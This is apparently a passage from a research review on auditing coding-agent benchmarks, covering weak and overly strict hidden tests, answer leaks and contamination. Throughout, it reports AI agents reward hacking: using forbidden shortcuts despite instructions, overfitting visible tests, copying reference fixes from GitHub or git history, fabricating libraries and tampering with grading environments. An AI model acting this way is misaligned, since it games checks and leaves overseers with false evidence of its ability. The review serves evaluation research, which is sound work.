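Even if a gap doesn't prove cheating, a very large one might make it more likely. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, tested this by planting optional shortcuts in prediction tasks. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on the row's features $x$, so an agent can learn it and apply it to new data. The second, $b_e$, is a random offset for entity $e$. Every entity in the public test set also appears in the training data, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging that entity's training rows. The held-out set contains only new entities, so these estimates are useless there.

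AI judges classified 57% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, the median increase in error from the public to the held-out set was 1.005 in the runs classified as hacking and 0.012 in the others. On the third task, which measured accuracy, the median drop was 25 points in the runs classified as hacking and half a point in the others.

The contrast is striking but partly circular, because the judges saw the held-out scores and were instructed to classify a run as reward hacking if it had the expected gap between public and held-out performance. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check that their labels are coherent and do not claim that it validates them. They also compared the judges' labels with human annotations, mostly on difficult cases. Each of the two main judges matched the human label in 19 of the 25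 cases that had clear labels.

It is also debatable whether using the offsets is cheating. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers would want the agent to use their past records. In half of the runs, the instructions were only to get the lowest possible error on the public test set, so the agent had no clear way of knowing that the held-out set required a method that works for new entities.

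*hacktrace* (2026) reports gaps on programming tests for 20 training runs of a model. The gap was between 8 and 25 points in the runs it classifies as honest, and between 33 and 98 in those it classifies as hacking. In three more runs, the model ended up passing no tests, which made the gap zero. A very large gap may therefore be a good reason to look for cheating, but honest work can also produce a substantial one.

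### Telling the explanations apart

To find out whether an agent cheated, an experimenter can start by reading its code and log. A table of stored answers is strong evidence of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking in programming tasks and that held-out tests improved detection very little.

Less blatant cases require more judgment. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes ordinary false passes, caused by weak tests, from reward hacking, which depends on how the agent obtained the pass. Its "visible-test overfitting" category covers code written around the specific inputs, expected outputs, file names or settings in the visible tests. An automated review found this in 30% of one model's attempts at software tasks. In one example, an agent working on a date library noticed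 that the visible tests used the default settings and added a special case for them. That might be overfitting, but programmers also read tests to learn what the software should do.

These attempts passed the task's tests 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether overfitting made the patches worse or the model overfit more often on harder tasks.

An agent's comments can show what it knew. A third AI judge found that in 59% of the BaitBench runs that both judges classified as hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Simple ignorance is therefore unlikely in those runs, though an agent can identify a pattern in the data without believing that using it is forbidden.

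Changing the instructions is a more direct test. In the other half of the BaitBench runs, Prasad and colleagues told the agents not to rely on overlapping entities or similar shortcuts. GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking fell from 62% to 38%, so in many cases it could evidently have done the task without the shortcut. The average for all seven agents fell only from 60% to 54%. Using a shortcut after being explicitly told not to is stronger evidence of cheating than using it without that instruction.

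Another approach is to make an honest pass impossible. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it. Giving agents the option to stop and refer the task to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. The task was equally impossible in both conditions, so inability to solve it can't explain the drop. The pressure to submit something seems to have mattered a great deal.

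An experimenter can test whether an agent fails held-out tests from inability by showing it similar tests. If it then does well on the held-out suite, it had the ability and lacked only the feedback. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that more tests help when the agent is capable of the work but can backfire when it is too hard. The SQL result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. The held-out score is a better measure here than the gap, because the harder tests, if they count toward the visible score, can lower it and shrink the gap without any improvement in the program.

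The held-out suite may also be harder than the visible one. To measure this, an experimenter could have agents work from the specification alone and run both suites on the results. Any gap in scores would then reflect the difference between the suites, because the agents would have had no visible tests to overfit. Subtracting it from the gap found when agents can see the visible tests would give a better estimate of how much those tests distorted the work. The experimenter would have to limit how often developers see the held-out scores, since a held-out suite loses its value with repeated use.

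None of these comparisons can show whether a held-out test checks for something the specification doesn't require. A reference version that passes both suites proves only that one program can pass them, and its developers may have shared the test writers' unstated assumptions. Someone has to check each held-out test against the specification, preferably without knowing which agents failed it.

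## Audits of whether hidden tests give the right answer

Auditors need different methods to find weak tests, which pass wrong patches, and strict tests, which fail correct ones. They can prove that a suite is weak by finding one wrong patch that passes. To prove that a test is too strict, they have to work out what the task required, because a patch that fails may be wrong.

### Tests that pass wrong patches

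Weak tests were already a problem in early research on automated program repair. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that earlier researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the tests the tools had used, and had been accepted because of errors in the software that ran the evaluation. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality, which is enough to pass if no test checks what the deleted code did.

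*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus (2023) exposed the same weakness in HumanEval and MBPP, two popular collections of short programming problems used to evaluate language models. EvalPlus did this by giving the collections up to 80 times as many tests.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test.

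To find faults that no existing test covers, they built PatchDiff, which looks for a test on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently:

1. Run the project's tests and record which functions lead to the changed code.
2. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
3. Show a language model both patches and ask for a test of one of these functions that passes under one patch and fails under the other.
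4. Run each test 20 times under each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of them was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected real coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the bug but also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The reference patch still rejects those points.

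Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the test suites. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affects but no existing test reaches. It then wrote faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. If a variant also passed the stronger suite, GPT-5 wrote a new test to reject it. Some variants were correct but different from the reference patch, according to a majority of three AI judgments. If a new test failed one of those, GPT-5 loosened the test.

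The stronger suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 submissions changed rank. The leading scores were so close together that the rank changes are less dramatic than they sound. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same patches and still changed 24 ranks. Harder tasks don't appear to have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection in several programming languages, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

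*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked patches by Claude Opus 4.8, which had resolved 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified according to the hidden tests. For each passing patch, an AI auditor tried to write a test that the reference patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. After the audit, only 58.2% of the tasks still had a passing patch, a loss of 31.5% of the 425 patches that had passed the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues describe the loss as 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the loss as a share of all 500 tasks.

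### Is a different patch a wrong patch?

All these methods treat the reference patch as correct, and most treat any departure from it as suspicious. But an issue often leaves details unspecified, so two patches can behave differently and both be correct.

Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the patches PatchDiff singled out by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If the undecided ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 28% from the patches PatchDiff singled out alone. In 27% of the sample, the difference arose because the agent's patch did something extra, such as handling another kind of input, and in only 5% because it left something out. An extra safeguard can improve a patch, but it can also break behavior that somebody relies on.

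One of Yu and colleagues' examples is similarly debatable. A Django issue is a request to change how the software passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. In 25 cases, an agent's patch left out the conversion and passed, because the original test uses only a text password. The new test supplies other values, such as an integer. A user who typed a numeric password without quotation marks would hit an error, but Yu and colleagues' short description of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

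They inspected all 500 suites for tests that were too strict, found tests tied to details of the reference patch in 53, and corrected them before calculating their results. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The inspection didn't catch everything, since Shen and colleagues later overturned eight of the suites' rejections in their own sample of Django patches.

Ma and colleagues' rule is the least selective, because it counts any detectable difference in behavior between the two patches, whether or not the issue required that behavior. Their 31.5% is therefore a rate of detectable differences, and the rate of wrong patches is probably lower.

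A narrower rule avoids much of this problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the agent's patch. This rule finds only regressions, where a patch changes behavior that the reference fix preserves, and misses incomplete fixes. Even so, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches met the definition, though a small model had written them. Two of the researchers independently checked 15 of these verdicts. One agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so even this rule probably counts some correct patches as wrong.

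Experimenters can also check the tests by asking the people who would have to accept the patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 265 passing patches by agents from 2024 and 2025, without knowing who had written them. They would have refused about half, after a large adjustment for their own inconsistency. When METR mixed in 47 of the reference patches, all of which the projects had once accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. Their reasons for refusing a patch included poor style as well as faulty behavior, so the result doesn't show that half of the passing patches fail to do what the issue asked. Experimenters therefore need to tell overseers which standard to apply, because an overseer who follows the maintainers' standard and rejects working but badly written code would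 get a high over-rejection rate against the tests.

### Proofs in place of tests

Ma and colleagues argue that adding tests cannot fully solve the problem, because any finite suite leaves some inputs untested. They propose formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do for every permitted input. A proof checker can confirm that the code meets the specification.

One of their tasks concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that was cutting off parts of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. If $V$ is the full set of points, the specification for the left and right edges is

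$$\forall v \in V:\ x_{\min} \le v_x \le x_{\max}, \qquad \exists\, a, b \in V:\ a_x = x_{\min},\ b_x = x_{\max}$$

The first part of the specification requires every point to lie between the edges. The second requires each edge to touch a point. Without the second part, code that drew enormous margins around every plot would satisfy the specification.

Language models wrote a specification like this for each task in SWE-bench Verified. They also translated the reference patch into a language that a verifier can check, and wrote axioms, which are assumptions about the existing functions that the patch calls. Ma and colleagues accepted a task only if the translated patch satisfied the specification and the old, buggy code violated it. Copies of the patch with one small fault added also had to violate the specification in most cases. AI auditors then looked for wrong programs that satisfied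 the specification and for correct behavior that violated it.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove that a Python patch resolves an issue. The verifier can't confirm that the axioms are true of the real functions, that the translated code does the same as the Python, or that the specification captures what the issue asks for. The models that wrote the specifications had access to the reference patch and the hidden tests, so a specification may require a choice that the issue left open, as an overly strict test does.

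Opus scored 85% on the hidden tests without a specification and about 95% when Ma and colleagues gave it a finished one. Having to write its own specification did not improve its score. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest failed mostly because they covered too few of the functions involved in the issue. An overseer who asks an agent to prove its own patch correct may therefore get a valid proof of too weak a claim.

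Ma and colleagues also conclude that a specification has to be formal to help. After further checks, the pass rate fell by only 0.9 points for patches written from formal specifications, compared with 17.8 points for patches written from structured English. But some of this gap may come from differences in the checks. Patches from formal specifications had to satisfy the specification and match the verified code, while patches from structured English were checked by the auditor that looks for any difference from the reference patch, which is a stricter standard.

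### Tests that fail correct patches

In its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of overly strict tests. Narrow tests require a particular implementation, and wide tests check for behavior that the task description doesn't mention.

An example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. The issue asks pyreverse to show type hints, which are notes about the kind of value a variable should hold. The maintainers put part of the fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

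```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions this name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. The patch then counts as defective although no test has checked what it does. This task stayed in SWE-bench after Jimenez and colleagues screened for naming errors to exclude tasks like it. It also passed OpenAI's 2024 review, in which three hired engineers examined each of 1,699 tasks and OpenAI kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified.

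The example of wide tests concerns `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The issue given to the models was that the function misses the root zero. The maintainers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of all tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

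The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. This selection favors faulty tasks, since a test that rejects correct patches can cause a model to fail. If the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would put the overall rate at 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because a model can pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the detail it requires.

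### Estimates for whole collections

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the overall rate of overspecified tasks with two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges read each task's description and tests, but not the reference patch or the rest of the code. They had to imagine several competent developers, each writing a correct fix without seeing the tests, and decide whether all the fixes would pass. A task counted as overspecified if both judges thought some reasonable fix would fail.

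Audits flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value not mentioned in the issue.

In validation, the judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found overspecified and 4% of the tasks that appeared to be fine. Correcting the 23% figure for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula changes it by only about a point. However, the validation tasks were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

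To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests where they required something the descriptions left open. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference patch and the agents' patches that had already passed. They then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behavior, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test can let wrong patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged. When Claude was required to loosen something, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case that the removed requirement covered. When Claude could leave the tests alone, it changed none of them. This supports the judges' flags, but it isn't independent evidence,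 because the same model was one of the judges. The 61% is an upper bound on how many of the failed patches were correct.

Studies that take their defective patches from SWE-bench Verified may be labeling many correct patches as defective. The top 30 submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so on average each failed about 127 tasks, about 81 of them flagged. The loosened tests would let a median of 45 more patches per submission pass. If all of them were correct, which is the upper bound, over a third of the patches that such a study labels defective would be correct. Some of the failed patches that Li's AI reviewers accepted may therefore have been correct.

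A small check by METR suggests that hidden tests reject valid patches less often. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But they also rejected many patches that had passed the tests, sometimes for poor style, so a failing patch they rejected may still have worked. With only 27 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a valid failing patch runs from about 1% to 18%.

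Zhang and colleagues required a demonstration for every SWE-Gym test alleged to be too strict. If either of two AI models suspected that an assertion was too strict, AI agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail. The task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated.

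By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) have tests that reject at least one correct fix. SWE-Gym had not been screened by hand, as SWE-bench Verified had been by OpenAI, which may explain why the rate is so much higher. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but whether that fix is reasonable is still a judgment. Two of the researchers examined 45 of the suspected assertions without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code settled the disputed detail.

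Better evidence comes from the tasks that Zhang and colleagues repaired by adding the missing requirement to the description. The small model they were studying then solved these tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight. The model could evidently do the work and had lacked only the information.

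In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests were strict enough to reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. An experimenter who picks hard tasks to collect more defective patches will therefore also collect more correct patches that are mislabelled as defective.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, made with Claude's help. The most common fault it describes is tests that barely check the required behavior. Another task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, whose developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the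 benchmark uses their original test, which expects "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false. This test fails a correct patch and passes one that repeats the mistake.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then reviewed all 731 public tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89. The table shows the main defect in each.

| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
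| Unstated requirement | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | Wrong patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | Mostly, correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | Various | 15 | 6 |

In a typical case of an unstated requirement, the task was to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. If Vuls couldn't read an application's name, the test required the folder name without its ending ("Sample"), but agents that followed the description kept the ending ("Sample.app"). The repaired description includes an instruction to remove it. In a case of insufficient tests, the task was to add a cache to Flipt, but the tests covered only the cache's error handling, so a cache that never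 stored or returned anything would have passed.

The grading faults come mostly from how graders run and score the tests, rather than from what the tests demand. Some graders ran a project's entire test suite and ran out of memory. Others counted any unrelated failure in a file against the patch. On one Flipt task, every correct patch had to edit a configuration file that the hidden tests also edited. The two edits conflicted, so the grader couldn't install the hidden tests and recorded a failure.

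Dan and colleagues found the defects in several rounds. An early automated audit led engineers to revise many of the task descriptions. An AI agent then compared each task's description with its tests and reference patch. Separately, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. These last two audits flagged 200 tasks. The attempts exposed 39 that the comparison had missed, because some defects only become visible when a capable agent writes a reasonable patch and the tests reject it.

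Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. They recorded whether each one was correct and cited the relevant line of the tests or description. A second engineer independently reviewed the high-priority flags. The engineers required a description to state any behavior that the hidden tests checked, but not how the reference patch implemented it. They did not loosen tests to suit a description. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 43 were left unchanged, 68 were repaired and 89 were discarded. Dan and colleagues repaired another 323 tasks that had not been flagged during a final review of the whole set, mostly by changing the software that runs the tests.

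Dan and colleagues checked revised descriptions by blind re-implementation. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone, and they released the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence than a pass by the reference patch, whose developers already knew what they intended. But one passing solution can't show that every correct solution would pass, and the check doesn't test whether wrong solutions would fail.

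### Why the counts differ

Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 tasks, 66% of the public set. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the same tasks were broken, and had withdrawn its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

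Much of the disagreement comes from what the two teams counted. OpenAI counted tasks with serious flaws in the description or tests, while Dan and colleagues counted every task they changed individually, including 223 where they altered only the grading files. Without the rows for grading faults and miscellaneous changes, their total is 212 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate.

The match is partly luck. The 212 include 22 tasks whose description gave away the solution, a fault outside OpenAI's four main categories. They also include many tasks that needed only a short clarification, which a reviewer might not call broken. OpenAI's engineers looked only at what the filter had flagged, so their count omits any faults it missed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks for overspecified tests alone.

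Between its two audits, OpenAI also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and put wide tests under "underspecified prompts". The second change attributes the problem to the description rather than the test. A wide test can check a reasonable requirement and still wrongly fail an agent that was never told about it. The new category fits Dan and colleagues' approach, which adds the requirement to the description instead of weakening the test.

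The audits differ most on how common weak tests are. OpenAI's investigators named weak tests as the most common problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and its engineers did so in 9.4%. Dan and colleagues found that they were the main defect in 34 tasks (4.7%). But Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 16.5 points. Reading a test suite seems to reveal fewer gaps than trying to get a wrong patch past it, so the repaired benchmark probably still contains many weak tests.

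### When almost every patch passes

The repairs removed many false failures, and agents have also improved. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, leaving four failures. With so few failures, the benchmark is nearly useless for measuring how well an overseer catches that agent's mistakes. An overseer who rejects three of the four failed patches has a measured catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 95%. If the patch the overseer accepted is actually correct, the true catch rate on these patches is 100%. At least one agent has solved each of the 642 tasks, so the tests can be passed, but a particular patch that fails them may still be correct.

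Weak tests are an even bigger problem here. If just 1% of the 638 passing patches are wrong, the tests missed about six defects and caught at most four. An overseer who catches all six gets no credit, and the experimenter records six over-rejections. At Wang and colleagues' rate of 11%, the tests would have missed about 70 defects.

Using weaker agents would supply more failures. The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested failed about 376 times, but the four weakest account for about 240 of those failures. Many of the failures involve the same few tasks, so they are far from independent. If Li is right that stronger agents' mistakes are harder to spot, a catch rate measured on the weaker systems would overstate how many of the best systems' mistakes an overseer would catch.

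Finding the defects among passing patches takes much longer than checking four failures by hand. If one passing patch in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to examine about 1,000 of them to find ten defects, and has to be skilled enough to recognize all ten.

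## Evidence that hidden answers leak

Even a sound test suite is of little use if the agent or the overseer can find the answer beforehand. SWE-bench and its successors are especially vulnerable because their tasks are problems people have already solved in public. The fix is on GitHub and often in the project's release notes, and it may well be in the training data of a model trained on open-source code. The table groups the known leaks by how the answer becomes available.

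| Route | Agent's work | Overseer's verdict | Reference outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent can write the fix from memory | An AI reviewer may remember the fix too | Mostly sound, but memory can help a patch pass overly strict tests |
| Material left in the task | The agent can find the fix in the project's history or the instructions | Affected if the overseer gets the same files | Mostly sound |
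| Retrieval from the network | The agent can copy the fix | Affected if the overseer is online, or reads a log that contains the fix | Mostly sound |
| Grading in an altered environment | The agent can pass without doing the task | Affected if the overseer sees the false test result | Wrong |

A fix that the agent remembered or copied usually works, so its label is right. But the overseer is then judging the maintainers' code, and its verdict is weak evidence of how well it would judge code the agent wrote itself.

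### What models remember

OpenAI also looked for contamination in its February 2026 analysis criticizing the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the release notes list it under 4.1.

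As with Pylint's `get_annotation`, an equally good patch that used a different name would fail, so whether an agent passes the hidden tests on this task depends on what it has read.

To find out how common such memories are, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and reference patch, and it had up to 15 turns in which it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information the replies contained, from none to strong. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

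All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. When given only a task's identifier and asked for its text and fix, Gemini produced the exact new pattern for valid usernames. Claude quoted, word for word, a comment that another fix had removed.

The probe shows that the models had been exposed to the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. A model that can reproduce a fix under persistent questioning may not produce it while working on the task, or might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI argues that exposed models are more likely to succeed, but it supports this with cases like `edit_only` and does not compare scores with and without exposure. It also published examples of strong contamination without saying how many tasks they came from.

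*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect on scores. In its first step, human experts revealed an issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its replies contained details not yet revealed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified. The weakest sign was naming the right file or function, which a model could sometimes guess from general knowledge of Django. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled code from the fix or details of the tests.

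The researchers then disguised the projects with software that renamed the files, classes and functions the agent saw (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the issue, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug, all without changing what the program did. On the full set of 500 tasks, three models' scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, dropped 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the issue had little effect.

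Unfamiliar names could make any task harder, so Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. But on SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A drop of that size here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Knowing a project's layout is also different from remembering a fix, and a programmer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage.

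### Answers left in the task

Git, the program most projects use to track changes, stores old versions of the code alongside the current one. Each SWE-bench task comes in a container, a packaged environment with a copy of the project set back to its state before the fix. But these copies were made long after the fix, so they still contained the later versions unless somebody had removed them. An agent that searched the project's full history could find the answer without network access.

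Dan and colleagues trace the first report of this leak to a 2025 GitHub issue titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation", which the user jacobkahn filed with SWE-bench. Another user, joe-needham, reported the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro that year. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench's developers responded by removing the later history from their containers and did more cleanup in early 2026. The fix did not help people still using old copies, including Jain's company, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

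The repair also missed some related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the software that built its containers had removed later history only from Python projects, so SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection in other programming languages, was still leaking. Removing the link to the online repository had not helped, because the history was stored locally and some task descriptions contained the pull request number, which an agent could search for. After a proper cleanup, none of eight models scored higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

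Training can teach a model to exploit the leak. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) traced the jump to the project histories and found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which found the leak in its own training containers, also describes the behavior as learned rather than incidental.

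Task instructions can also leak the answer. Dan and colleagues faulted 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks mainly for this. The instructions for one of them, from the email program Tutanota, included which block of code to change and in which function. The repaired version includes only which errors the program should raise and when.

A full task description is hard to distinguish from one that leaks the solution. Engineers rejected the auditors' complaints about 45 tasks, and for 26 of these the complaint was that the instructions leaked the solution. Adding missing requirements makes the distinction harder, because each added detail reveals more about the official fix.

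### Answers fetched during the run

During work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks.

Some of the 114 lost successes may be ordinary variation, because an agent that solves a task once can fail it the next time. Counting changes in both directions helps separate this variation from the effect of the leaks, because chance alone would produce similar numbers each way. Dan and colleagues cite such a count from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair of the same benchmark. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

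In Jain's audit, an AI auditor read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Jain removed the history and restricted network access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

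Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than the share of copied fixes. If the auditor was right, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but closing the leaks lowered the score by 14. The agent could apparently still solve about three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied. In Dan and colleagues' case, the figure was 68%.

For a study of overseers, the share of copied fixes matters more than the drop in the score. If 63% of the patches labeled correct are close copies of the reference patch, the over-rejection rate mostly measures how often the overseer rejects the maintainers' code. The rate could be very different for an agent's original work.

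The amount of copying varies widely. Dan and colleagues found that in later runs with the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Jain found that attempts to retrieve answers were more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

Agents also search more when they suspect that a task is a test. In one of Jain's examples, the container was built years after the bug was reported and included a version of the program in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Snorkel AI (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 observing that a task seemed to match a change in the public version of the program Immich. The model then checked whether it had network access to look the change up.

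### Grading in an environment the agent has altered

These leaks all leave the tests intact, but the test results become unreliable when the grader runs the tests in the same container where the agent worked. SWE-Bench Pro's original software did this, restoring the test files before grading but not the other programs in the container. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a scripted agent that got full marks by tampering with a program the grader relied on, without changing any of the project's code.

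Real agents did something similar after Dan and colleagues closed the network. When they could not download a software library they needed, some fabricated one outside the patch. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, did it too. These patches passed in the agent's container but failed in a fresh one, where the fabricated files were missing. The original grading would have counted an overseer's rejection of such a patch as an over-rejection.

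An altered environment can also make a correct patch fail. In some runs, an agent set its changes aside and then restored them, which left outdated compiled files behind. Python treated these files as current, so the grader tested the old code.

### What the defenses leave open

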